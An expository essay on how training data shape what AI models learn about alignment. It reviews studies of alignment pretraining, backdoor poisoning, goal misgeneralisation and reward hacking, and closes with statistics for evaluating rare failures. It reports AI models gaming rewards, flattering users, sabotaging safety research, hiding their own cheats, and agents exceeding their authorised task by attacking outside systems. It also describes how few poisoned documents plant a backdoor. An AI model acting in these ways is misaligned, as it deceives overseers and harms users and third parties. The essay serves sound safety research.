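Developers can also change the material that fine-tuning selects from. Much of the writing about AI on the web describes machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model may learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave the same way. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in their scenarios when the AI had a name other than Claude. They think the model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining where safety training has gaps.

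In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of text about AI directly. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only that text. One model trained on the original web text, and another on a version with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more trained on the original text plus about 1% artificial documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and chose well for one model and badly for the other.

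The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. Before any fine-tuning, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the documents | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
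| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to situations the documents didn't cover. It also lasted through fine-tuning. When a prompt then asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained with ordinary text. Adding about 500 million tokens of the documents near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. However, average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

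Whether this is a small amount of data depends on the measure. One per cent is a small share, but the researchers wrote more than 2,800 documents about good behaviour for each covered question. That exceeds the roughly 1,000 exposures a smaller model needed to recall an invented fact. The test was also easy in one respect, because the model only had to recognise the better of two written actions. Recognising it is closer to having the feature than to acting on it over a long task.

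Results from larger models conflict. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found almost no lasting benefit. OpenAI trained separate copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, its reasoning model from 2025, on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good or bad AI behaviour. It then trained both copies to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

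On the original two-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In realistic conversations, the copy trained on bad behaviour usually did about as well as the one trained on good behaviour. On agent tasks, neither copy differed on average from a model trained without such documents.

The researchers suggest that both kinds of document made AI safety more prominent to the model, which may have helped in conversations. This would be a weaker kind of selection than optimists hope for, because the model would detect that a situation involves honesty without being more likely to be honest. But the researchers' documents were mostly fictional scenarios, whereas Anthropic's also explained the character it wanted and why. The two results may therefore reflect the type of document more than the method.

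### A few hundred poisoned documents

The clearest evidence that a model can learn a behaviour from very few examples comes from research on attacks. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pretrained on ordinary text that included some poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but 100 were too few for the attack to succeed.

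The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both. Its strength depended on the number of documents, not their share of the data. The same was true of a different backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

For the optimistic case, this means that a growing dataset need not dilute a behaviour the developers want. If a few hundred documents are enough for a small model, they may be enough for a large one too. As with facts, the model needs a certain number of exposures, which any developer could easily provide in this case.

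Anyone else who can put text on the web could supply a few hundred documents just as easily, and that many could also get into a collection of billions by accident. The poisoned models behaved normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

A backdoor is also a sudden switch in behaviour, the kind of function that Belrose and Pope expect training to disfavour. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can overcome the bias against abrupt functions. It doesn't refute their argument, which concerns switches that no example rewards, because the poisoned documents rewarded the switch directly.

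A model may still need many more documents to learn honesty than to learn a backdoor. The backdoor's trigger is a fixed string of characters, which is about as simple as a feature can be, and nothing else in the data predicted the gibberish. Honest reporting is harder to compute, and the model could learn a shortcut instead. So the constant number of documents is good evidence that more training data doesn't dilute the effect of the examples, but it is a poor estimate of how many examples honesty requires.

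### Cheap to instil and cheap to undo

If fine-tuning mainly selects among existing features, later training can select different ones. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that training on a small amount of harmless data, even about unrelated topics, could reverse emergent misalignment.

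Some of that reversal may not be real. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign the models almost immediately, but this turned out to be mainly due to a difference in answer length. When the researchers removed this difference, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Either way, fine-tuning had not changed the models' behaviour permanently.

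Good behaviour can be equally fragile. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied a *reward model*, a network that scores answers so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, with the harmful answer marked as the better one, reversed its preferences in seven other fields. Harmless narrow training did not reverse them, but it made the network's internal representations of sound and harmful answers less distinct. A fault of this kind could spread to models trained on the network's scores.

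*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) measured how much conflicting data it takes to override a motivation from earlier training. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models were trained on 190 million tokens of documents, mixed with ordinary text, about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about AIs that choose the cheapest crew. All the models were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter.

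This directly tests selection, because the fine-tuning examples fitted both motivations equally well. The model's later choices depended on the documents it had been trained on earlier. When the charter and the price conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on documents about cheap crews.

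Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the other motivation. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Fewer than 100,000 tokens had overridden the effect of 190 million. When asked about the charter in conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed it about as often as before.

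The three accounts make this less surprising. When both motivations fit every example, a slight preference from earlier training is enough to decide between them, and nothing in the fine-tuning data opposes it. Only the 164 conflicting examples could distinguish the motivations, and all of them favoured the same one. So the result depends less on the 2% than on the lack of examples favouring the other motivation. In another test, a tenth of the examples favoured each motivation, and the effect of the earlier documents still weakened.

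Models also followed rules less reliably when the fine-tuning examples didn't cover them. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the rate rose from 26% to 37%. These experiments mostly used one training run per condition in a single invented world, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn a whole set of principles but apply only those demonstrated in fine-tuning.

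Some training may make good behaviour last longer. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, after first training one of them with reinforcement learning on beneficial traits. That model's medical answers still got worse, though somewhat less than the other's, and its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less. The other model had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

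## The case that realistic data leave safety-relevant properties unlearned

A pessimist can accept that pretraining gives a model a concept of honesty and still doubt that realistic training data will make the model honest. Each of the three accounts gives a reason for this doubt, but researchers have demonstrated the mechanisms mostly on artificial tasks, so applying them to the honesty or restraint of a large model is an inference. In August 2026, Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpreting the internals of neural networks, argued separately that the main problem isn't a shortage of examples.

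### A hazard met once in a million examples

Suppose that in one training example in a million, an agent finds a password for a system outside its task. The right response is to leave the password alone and tell the user. One model gives this response a probability of 99%, and another gives it 1%. Their losses on the example are

−ln(0.99) ≈ 0.01 and −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.61.

The difference is 4.6, or 0.0000046 when averaged over a million examples. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% on all the other examples could gain as much by raising that probability to 90.0004%.

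The average loss also does not reflect how much damage a mistake does. Misusing the password might do a million times as much damage as a clumsy sentence in an ordinary reply, but each counts as one example in the average.

Exposures are scarce too. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of containing even one such case. If the right response took 1,000 exposures to learn, as the invented facts of Gaber and colleagues did, fine-tuning would need a billion conversations. A deployed model handling ten million conversations a day would encounter the hazard about ten times a day.

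This arithmetic is sound, and experiments by Michaud and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues show that networks learn rare tasks later, or not at all if the network is small. But the tasks in those experiments shared little or nothing with the rest of the data, whereas a hazard might share a lot with everyday cases. An agent that leaves a private calendar closed, or asks before it opens a locked folder, may be using the same feature that would stop it from using the password. If such cases make up one conversation in a thousand, a million conversations contain 1,000 exposures.

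The argument from frequency depends on whether the model treats the hazard as a special case or as an instance of a general rule. The evidence is mixed. When fine-tuning left out a rule, the largest model in Baines and colleagues' experiments still followed it about half the time, which is some generalisation but far too little for a safety rule.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

A model can fail to learn a property that is common in its training data if it learns a competing one instead. Being honest and pleasing the rater lead to the same answer in nearly all training conversations, so a model could learn either. The clearest experiments on this kind of ambiguity come from reinforcement learning.

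In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels. The agents were rewarded only for touching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

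The researchers then put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Breaking the correlation in about 2% of the levels, or some 2,000 out of 100,000, was enough to make the failure much less common. An agent that always ran to the right would have lost at most 2% of its reward, so a fairly small penalty changed what most agents learned.

In another game, agents received a reward for opening chests, and each chest took one key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key in sight was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for, because they had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

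In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied simplicity bias, reported similar failures. In one task, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, alongside a partner that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it could observe that its reward was negative.

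They also tested Gopher, a language model, with a prompt instead of further training. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which the model asked the user for two unknown values and then worked out a sum such as x + y − 3. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it usually asked a pointless question first, such as what 6 was. All ten dialogues fitted two rules, "ask for what you need to know" and "ask questions before answering".

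In all these cases the reward or the examples were correct, and the failures came from data in which two rules agreed. The researchers chose environments where the rules would agree, so the experiments don't measure how often this happens in practice. They do show that a competent agent can have the wrong goal without this showing in its training results. The CoinRun result is also partly encouraging, because a small number of the right levels fixed most of the problem.

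### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Language models provide more realistic cases, though usually without such clean controls. One example is *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had looked good in the company's standard tests and in trials with users.

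Unlike in CoinRun, the flattering model was better at earning the reward it was trained on, because users sometimes prefer a flattering answer to an honest one. More thumbs-up ratings of the same kind would have made the problem worse.

*Reward hacking* is earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a test program exit before it can report a failure. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew could be cheated. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to those tasks. When they asked it to help with the code for a study of reward hacking, it tried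 to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks. It seems to have learned "behave well in conversations like these", which is another narrow rule that fits the data. A different remedy was to state in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. As with the flawed code in Betley and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on what the behaviour implied about the assistant.

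According to slides by Soligo (2025), models fine-tuned on bad medical advice become harmful in general because general harmfulness is a more stable solution than harmfulness confined to medicine, and lowers the training loss more efficiently. Mixing good advice on many other subjects into the training data did not confine the harm to medicine, so the researchers had to directly penalise changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects.

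A model's output sometimes contains hints of what it has learned. OpenAI examined the written reasoning of its reasoning model o3-mini after fine-tuning had misaligned it. The original model sometimes mentioned that it was ChatGPT, while the fine-tuned model occasionally described its role as that of a "bad boy" instead.

It can be hard to find the proxy by reading the data. In the interview that Qureshi summarises, Owain Evans describes fine-tuning a model on Adolf Hitler's personal preferences, such as his favourite soup and favourite composer. After training, the model identified itself as Hitler. Each example was harmless on its own, so the dataset would have passed a thorough safety audit.

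In everyday use, the proxy may be "looks like good work". Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems often don't mention their own cheats, even to a user who would obviously want to know. In the writer's experience, models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. Competition would produce this if raters reward what they can see. But the observation is one organisation's impression, without a controlled comparison, and other experienced observers are more positive. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for staff at Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned, while still presenting alignment as unsolved.

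### Rules that depend on several conditions

The first account gives the weakest support to the pessimistic case. Safety rules often depend on several conditions at once, but most such rules are not parities, a kind of rule that is very hard for gradient descent to learn.

Suppose an agent may use a password only if the user owns the system, the task covers it and the password is still valid. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, the agent may use the password in one case out of eight. If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, the product of each condition and the label (whether use is allowed) averages 0.25. A few dozen examples are enough to distinguish a correlation of that size from noise, so gradient descent can find the conditions one by one.

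A true parity needs conditions that reverse one another. Some test tools let programmers mark a test as expected to fail, so that a failure means there is no problem and a pass means there is one. Whether a coding assistant is accurate when it reports "problem" or "no problem" then depends on which of the two it reports, whether the test passed, and whether the test was marked. Changing any one of these makes an accurate report false or a false report accurate. If all three varied at random, knowing only one or two of them would not help predict whether a report was accurate.

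In real projects they don't vary at random. If programmers have marked 2% of tests, the rule "the claim agrees with the raw result" is correct 98% of the time. The model then has a partial signal, so it isn't stuck at chance, but it also has an excellent shortcut. With realistic data, the difficulty may often come from competition with a shortcut rather than from the form of the feature.

The theorems about parities are proven, but it is only a conjecture that an important safety property has the same form, since nobody has measured the leap of honesty or of staying within a task. A pretrained model might also already represent "this report is accurate" as a single feature, in which case the number of conditions that make a report accurate would hardly matter.

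### The argument that alignment does not lower the loss

Writers on AI safety have long suspected that an AI system's skills carry over to new situations better than its good intentions. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicted that a system's abilities would at some point extend far beyond its training, while its good behaviour would prove shallow. His main analogy was evolution, which selected apes for passing on their genes but produced humans, who mostly care about other things.

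In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, Bushnaq tried to explain why this would happen. The post grew out of a discussion started by the alignment researcher Leo Gao, who complained that many alignment proposals contain a step of "magic" generalisation, in which developers train a model on behaviour they can check and hope it will also behave well where they can't. Gao wanted researchers to avoid this step, argue that theirs is smaller than their rivals', or test it thoroughly.

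Someone asked Gao whether humans might have a special ingredient that lets them generalise well from few examples, and whether alignment researchers should look for it. Bushnaq replied that there probably is one, but that by default it helps only with capabilities. He thinks problems with how alignment generalises don't come mainly from needing too much data or from too weak a preference for simple solutions.

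His main reason is that general ability lowers almost any training loss, while good values lower it only if somebody has designed the training very carefully. Every training environment contains errors its designers don't know about. If developers mean to train a model on weather records but feed it the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it will be worse at predicting the weather than they hoped, but it will still learn a lot. An error in data meant to teach values has no such side benefit. If raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the model with the best score will be agreeable.

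Even accurate ratings could favour the wrong motives. A model with something like human empathy might be slightly distracted during maths problems, wondering whether people think well of it or whether solving the problems is worthwhile. A model that cares only about the problems would score slightly better, and training would select it. Nobody knows whether an empathetic model would be distracted in this way, or whether the effect would be large enough to matter.

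The other half of the argument concerns mistakes that remain after training. Bushnaq imagines a model that has learned from a quirk in its data that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2. If it relies on this pattern while modelling a suspension bridge, its results will be inconsistent, and it can trace the error and stop making it. Another model might learn to value both being nice and making people dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but that desire won't make any calculation come out wrong. Whether the model tries to change it depends on its other desires, which came from the same flawed training.

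Humans went through something similar. They have learned to manage the adrenaline surge that helped their ancestors escape tigers and now gets in the way during a maths test, because they want to pass the test. But they haven't tried to make their sexual desires serve reproduction again now that condoms exist.

Eli Tyre objected to this kind of view in an earlier exchange with Bushnaq about training a model to accept correction. Tyre thought training would fail in the predicted way only if an internal proxy for accepting correction were the easiest solution to find, and he doubted it would be. Evolution had to work with proxies because a genome can hold very little knowledge about the world, and no ape was born with the concept of genetic fitness. A language model may already have the concept its developers want it to act on. Bushnaq replied that, late in training, a capable system could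 have any of many different goals and still score very well.

Tyre's point is strong when the labels are right, because training then doesn't favor a proxy that is harder to represent. It is weaker when the labels are systematically wrong, because the proxy then predicts them better than the intended property does.

The claim that values have no outside reference also fits some properties better than others. "Be good" has no obvious test in the physical world, but the accuracy of a test report does. If a model reports that a program works and the program then crashes, the error is visible. Such errors create training pressure to track test results accurately, but they create pressure to report those results truthfully only if somebody traces the crash back to the report and the training penalises the false report.

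### A shortage of examples or the wrong target

Bushnaq's claim differs from a claim about sample complexity in what it predicts when the data grow. Suppose raters choose between pairs of answers, and prefer the honest answer in 97% of pairs and a pleasant falsehood in the other 3%. "Choose the honest answer" then predicts the ratings with 97% accuracy. Suppose "choose what pleases this kind of rater" predicts them with 99% accuracy. If each rule states its confidence correctly, its average loss in bits is

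- honest: −0.97 log₂(0.97) − 0.03 log₂(0.03) ≈ 0.194;
- pleasing: −0.99 log₂(0.99) − 0.01 log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.081.

Each rating therefore favours the pleasing rule by about 0.114 bits on average, so ten thousand ratings favour it by about 1,140 bits. The honest rule uses more bits per example than the pleasing rule, so under the crossover formula of Marty and colleagues, no amount of this data would make a network switch from the pleasing rule to the honest one.

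If honesty did give the lowest loss and the model simply had too few examples to learn it, more ratings would help. These are the tests that could tell the two problems apart:

| What developers do | Too few examples | Property does not give the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data of the same kind | Behaviour improves | Behaviour stays the same or gets worse |
| Correct the wrong labels, without adding examples | Little change | Behaviour improves |
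| Use a method that learns from fewer examples | Behaviour improves | The model learns the proxy sooner |
| Compare the training loss of a model with the property and one without it | The model with the property has the lower loss | The model with the property has the higher loss |

Developers should measure behaviour on cases where the property and the proxy disagree, since other cases can't show which of the two a model has learned. For the most direct comparison, they could train one model on carefully corrected ratings and another on the original ratings, then calculate both models' loss on the original ratings. If the model trained on the corrected ratings does worse, the original ratings measured something other than the property.

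In a third situation, both rules fit the data equally well. This happened in CoinRun when every coin was at the end of the level. The reward was correct, but more levels of the same kind would not have helped. The agents needed levels with the coin somewhere else, and once they had some, agents that pursued the intended goal of getting the coin got more reward than agents that just went to the end.

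The sycophantic version of GPT-4o looks like a case of a wrong target, because the added ratings rewarded flattery. So do the coding tasks of MacDiarmid and colleagues, where cheating earned full reward. In both cases somebody identified the fault afterwards, so they support the claim that wrong targets occur, but not the broader claim that the desired values will fail to give the lowest loss by default. The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that developers can at least move the target in the right direction by rewarding good traits directly.

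No experiment has yet tested the argument's claim about self-correction. Researchers could give a model one flawed skill and one flawed value, let it work on long tasks while it keeps notes or trains on its own output, and measure which flaw shrinks. Bushnaq would expect only the flawed skill to improve.

### Models that went beyond their authorised task

In 2026, developers reported several cases in which advanced models went beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that a large group of the company's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July while taking part in a test of hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents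 that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during tests, according to Anadolu Agency (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

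These reports are good evidence that the most capable models do not yet reliably stay within the authorised task, but they do not establish why. METR's finding about the scoring program fits the account of competition, with "get a good score" as the proxy. But the agents may also have seen too few examples of such boundaries in training, or been rewarded for crossing them. Anthropic had set up its tests incorrectly, so its models may have been unable to tell that the targets were real.

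To tell these causes apart, a developer would need to know how many training examples involved a boundary of this kind, what the model did in them and what reward it received. The reports also describe failures but omit how many times models stopped at a boundary, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from them.

### What targeted data and better labels can change

The usual reply to the argument from frequency is that developers can make a hazard more common in the training data than it naturally is. If they write 1,000 examples of the password case and add them to 9,000 other conversations, its share rises from one in a million to one in ten. Learning the right response then lowers the average loss by 0.46 instead of 0.0000046. Developers could also give each rare example a larger weight in the loss. Results from CoinRun suggest that a small share may be enough.

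*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes that developers add training examples, in many different contexts, about the decisions that matter most: whether to evade human control, what to do with great power, and how a model should think about its own goals. The post warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system, and it doesn't claim that a broader training set would solve alignment on its own.

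Targeted data work only for hazards that somebody has thought of, and they can have side effects. *Selective Generalization* points out that training on documents about reward hacking may teach a model to hack rewards. It found a consistent trade-off between improving a model's capabilities and preserving its alignment. Adding alignment data to the mix did not eliminate the trade-off, and neither did several other methods, including one that removes from each update the part that would interfere with the alignment data. Soligo also failed to confine bad medical advice by adding good advice. Together, these results suggest that the content of the extra data and the way training uses them matter more than the quantity.

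Developers could address the argument about competition by correcting the 3% of ratings that favoured a pleasant falsehood. Honesty would then predict every rating, and the pleasing rule would lose its advantage. Only 300 of 10,000 ratings would need to change, but finding them could mean checking all 10,000, and the falsehoods that convinced the raters could also convince the checkers.

In Gao's discussion, someone replying to Bushnaq agreed that models probably already represent human values, but argued that a model that learned from fewer examples would still be valuable because developers could spend more effort on each one. With 1,000 hours of expert time, they can check 60,000 ratings for a minute each or 500 for two hours each. In two hours, an expert can rerun the tests, read the code and check whether the assistant's report was true. Developers could therefore get labels that are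 almost always right if 500 examples were enough to make the model's behaviour depend on honesty, but if the model needs 60,000, many of the labels will record only what looked true after a minute.

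## How much evidence would show that the property was learned

Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant on 500 carefully checked examples, and the assistant then correctly reports the results of 1,000 new test runs. If someone could check all 1,000 reports, this isn't enough to show that the assistant learned to report accurately, because an assistant that writes whatever will pass a check would get the same score.

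### Cases on which two rules agree

A test result is evidence for one rule over another only if it is more likely under that rule. Cases where reporting accurately and passing the check lead to the same report don't change the odds between those two rules, however many there are. If the rules disagree in 0.5% of cases, a random set of 200 cases has a 37% chance of containing no disagreement (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In a larger set, an assistant that follows the check would score about 99.5%, so it could be mistaken for an accurate assistant that makes occasional errors.

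D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used the term *underspecification* for cases where the data do not determine which of several equally accurate models the developer gets. It can affect even models that differ only in their random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites studies in which such models reached nearly the same accuracy but generalised differently to other kinds of input.

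The most useful tests are therefore cases where the rules disagree, as when researchers moved the coin in CoinRun. For the coding assistant, these could be reports that look uncheckable to the assistant but that the developer can verify. Developers need some idea of the competing rule to build such cases. Otherwise, they have to sample widely and count failures.

### The 3/p rule

If a model fails in a share p of cases, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p at 95% confidence, a developer needs enough tests to bring that probability down to 5%:

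(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20) ÷ (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3/p.

The last step uses ln(20) ≈ 3 and, for small p, −ln(1 − p) ≈ p. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a hundred takes about 300 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. If one test fails, the number of tests needed rises to about 4.7/p.

The number of tests needed depends less on the confidence level than on the failure rate to be ruled out. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies agents trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence it would take 59. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of 5% or more would have failed at least once in those 59 episodes at least 95% of the time, not that the model has a 95% probability of being safe.

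Developers can reduce the testing needed by constructing cases that contain the hazard. The password hazard arises once in a million conversations. Showing that the agent misuses the password less than 10% of the time when the hazard arises takes 29 encounters without a failure, which requires about 29 million random conversations or 29 constructed cases. The constructed cases are good evidence only if the agent treats them like real ones.

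The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the scorer notices every failure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that the counts behind AI developers' published zero and near-zero results were not comparable. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither count can replace n in the formula. A "0%" reported without counts is even harder to interpret, because it could be two failures in 500 tests, rounded down.

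*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any testing budget, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is uninformative. By the 3/p rule, 100,000 tests that find no harm cannot rule out rates below about one in 33,000. A stricter scorer that also counts borderline answers can help because the events it counts are more common. But the developer then learns the rate of borderline answers and still has to work out how often serious ones occur.

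### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 1% chance of answering it, or a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*, and they use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

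Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

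Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues as follows:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Elicitation probability |
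|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

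They also gave a model thousands of different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instruction in the test had raised the probability of the bad answer above 50%, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. Such forecasts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but too imprecise to certify a very low failure rate.

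The method needs far fewer queries than the 3/p rule because it assumes more. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the queries in use, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model. The ten riskiest test queries must also show the shape of the tail. A backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted would probably break this second assumption, because queries without the trigger need not become gradually riskier as they become more like it. The experiments were also smaller in scale than a real deployment, and their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test.

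Estimating very small elicitation probabilities can take many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. The open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

Researchers reduced the number of samples needed by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as a thousandth of one. This method, called *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. It also worked for sycophancy. It requires access to the model's weights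 and a scorer that recognises the bad answers.

Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to answer harmfully. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully about once in eight million attempts. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, they estimated 28%. Testing one wording millions of times therefore can't replace testing many wordings.

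### Sampling requirements as well as examples

Developers usually want a model to meet more requirements than anyone can list. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) treat the listed requirements as a sample from a larger population and ask whether a model that meets these will also meet the rest. They call their framework *Aligned-PAC*, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which underlies the standard definition of sample complexity.

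Each requirement consists of a loss, a distribution of examples and a threshold for the acceptable average loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this triple a proxy, because it stands in for one aspect of what people want. For a coding assistant, the loss could be 1 for a false report and 0 for a true one, the distribution sessions in which the user is in a hurry, and the threshold 0.01.

The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drift a little to the left or right, and a model can lower its average loss by predicting these harmless differences more accurately. A second model might predict them slightly less well but respond far better to rare hazards. The first model could still have the lower average loss, although it is much more dangerous. The car also learns bad habits from human drivers, such as rolling through stop signs.

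Aligned-PAC would make ordinary driving one requirement and avoiding collisions another, with examples for the second drawn mainly from hazardous situations. Once the model meets the threshold for ordinary driving, predicting it even better earns nothing and cannot make up for collisions. The goal is to minimise

the probability that a randomly drawn requirement has an average loss above its threshold.

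Standard learning theory covers how many examples a learner needs. Aligned-PAC also covers how many requirements must be included in training. A model could generalise perfectly to new examples of every requirement it was trained on and still violate most of the requirements it wasn't trained on.

### What the validation theorem costs

To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each requirement a score, which is zero if the model's true average loss is within the threshold and the square of the excess otherwise. The *misalignment gap* is the average score over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements.

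The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N new requirements and N training requirements, test the model on k new examples of each, and subtract one average score from the other. All losses and thresholds must lie between 0 and 1. The estimate is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

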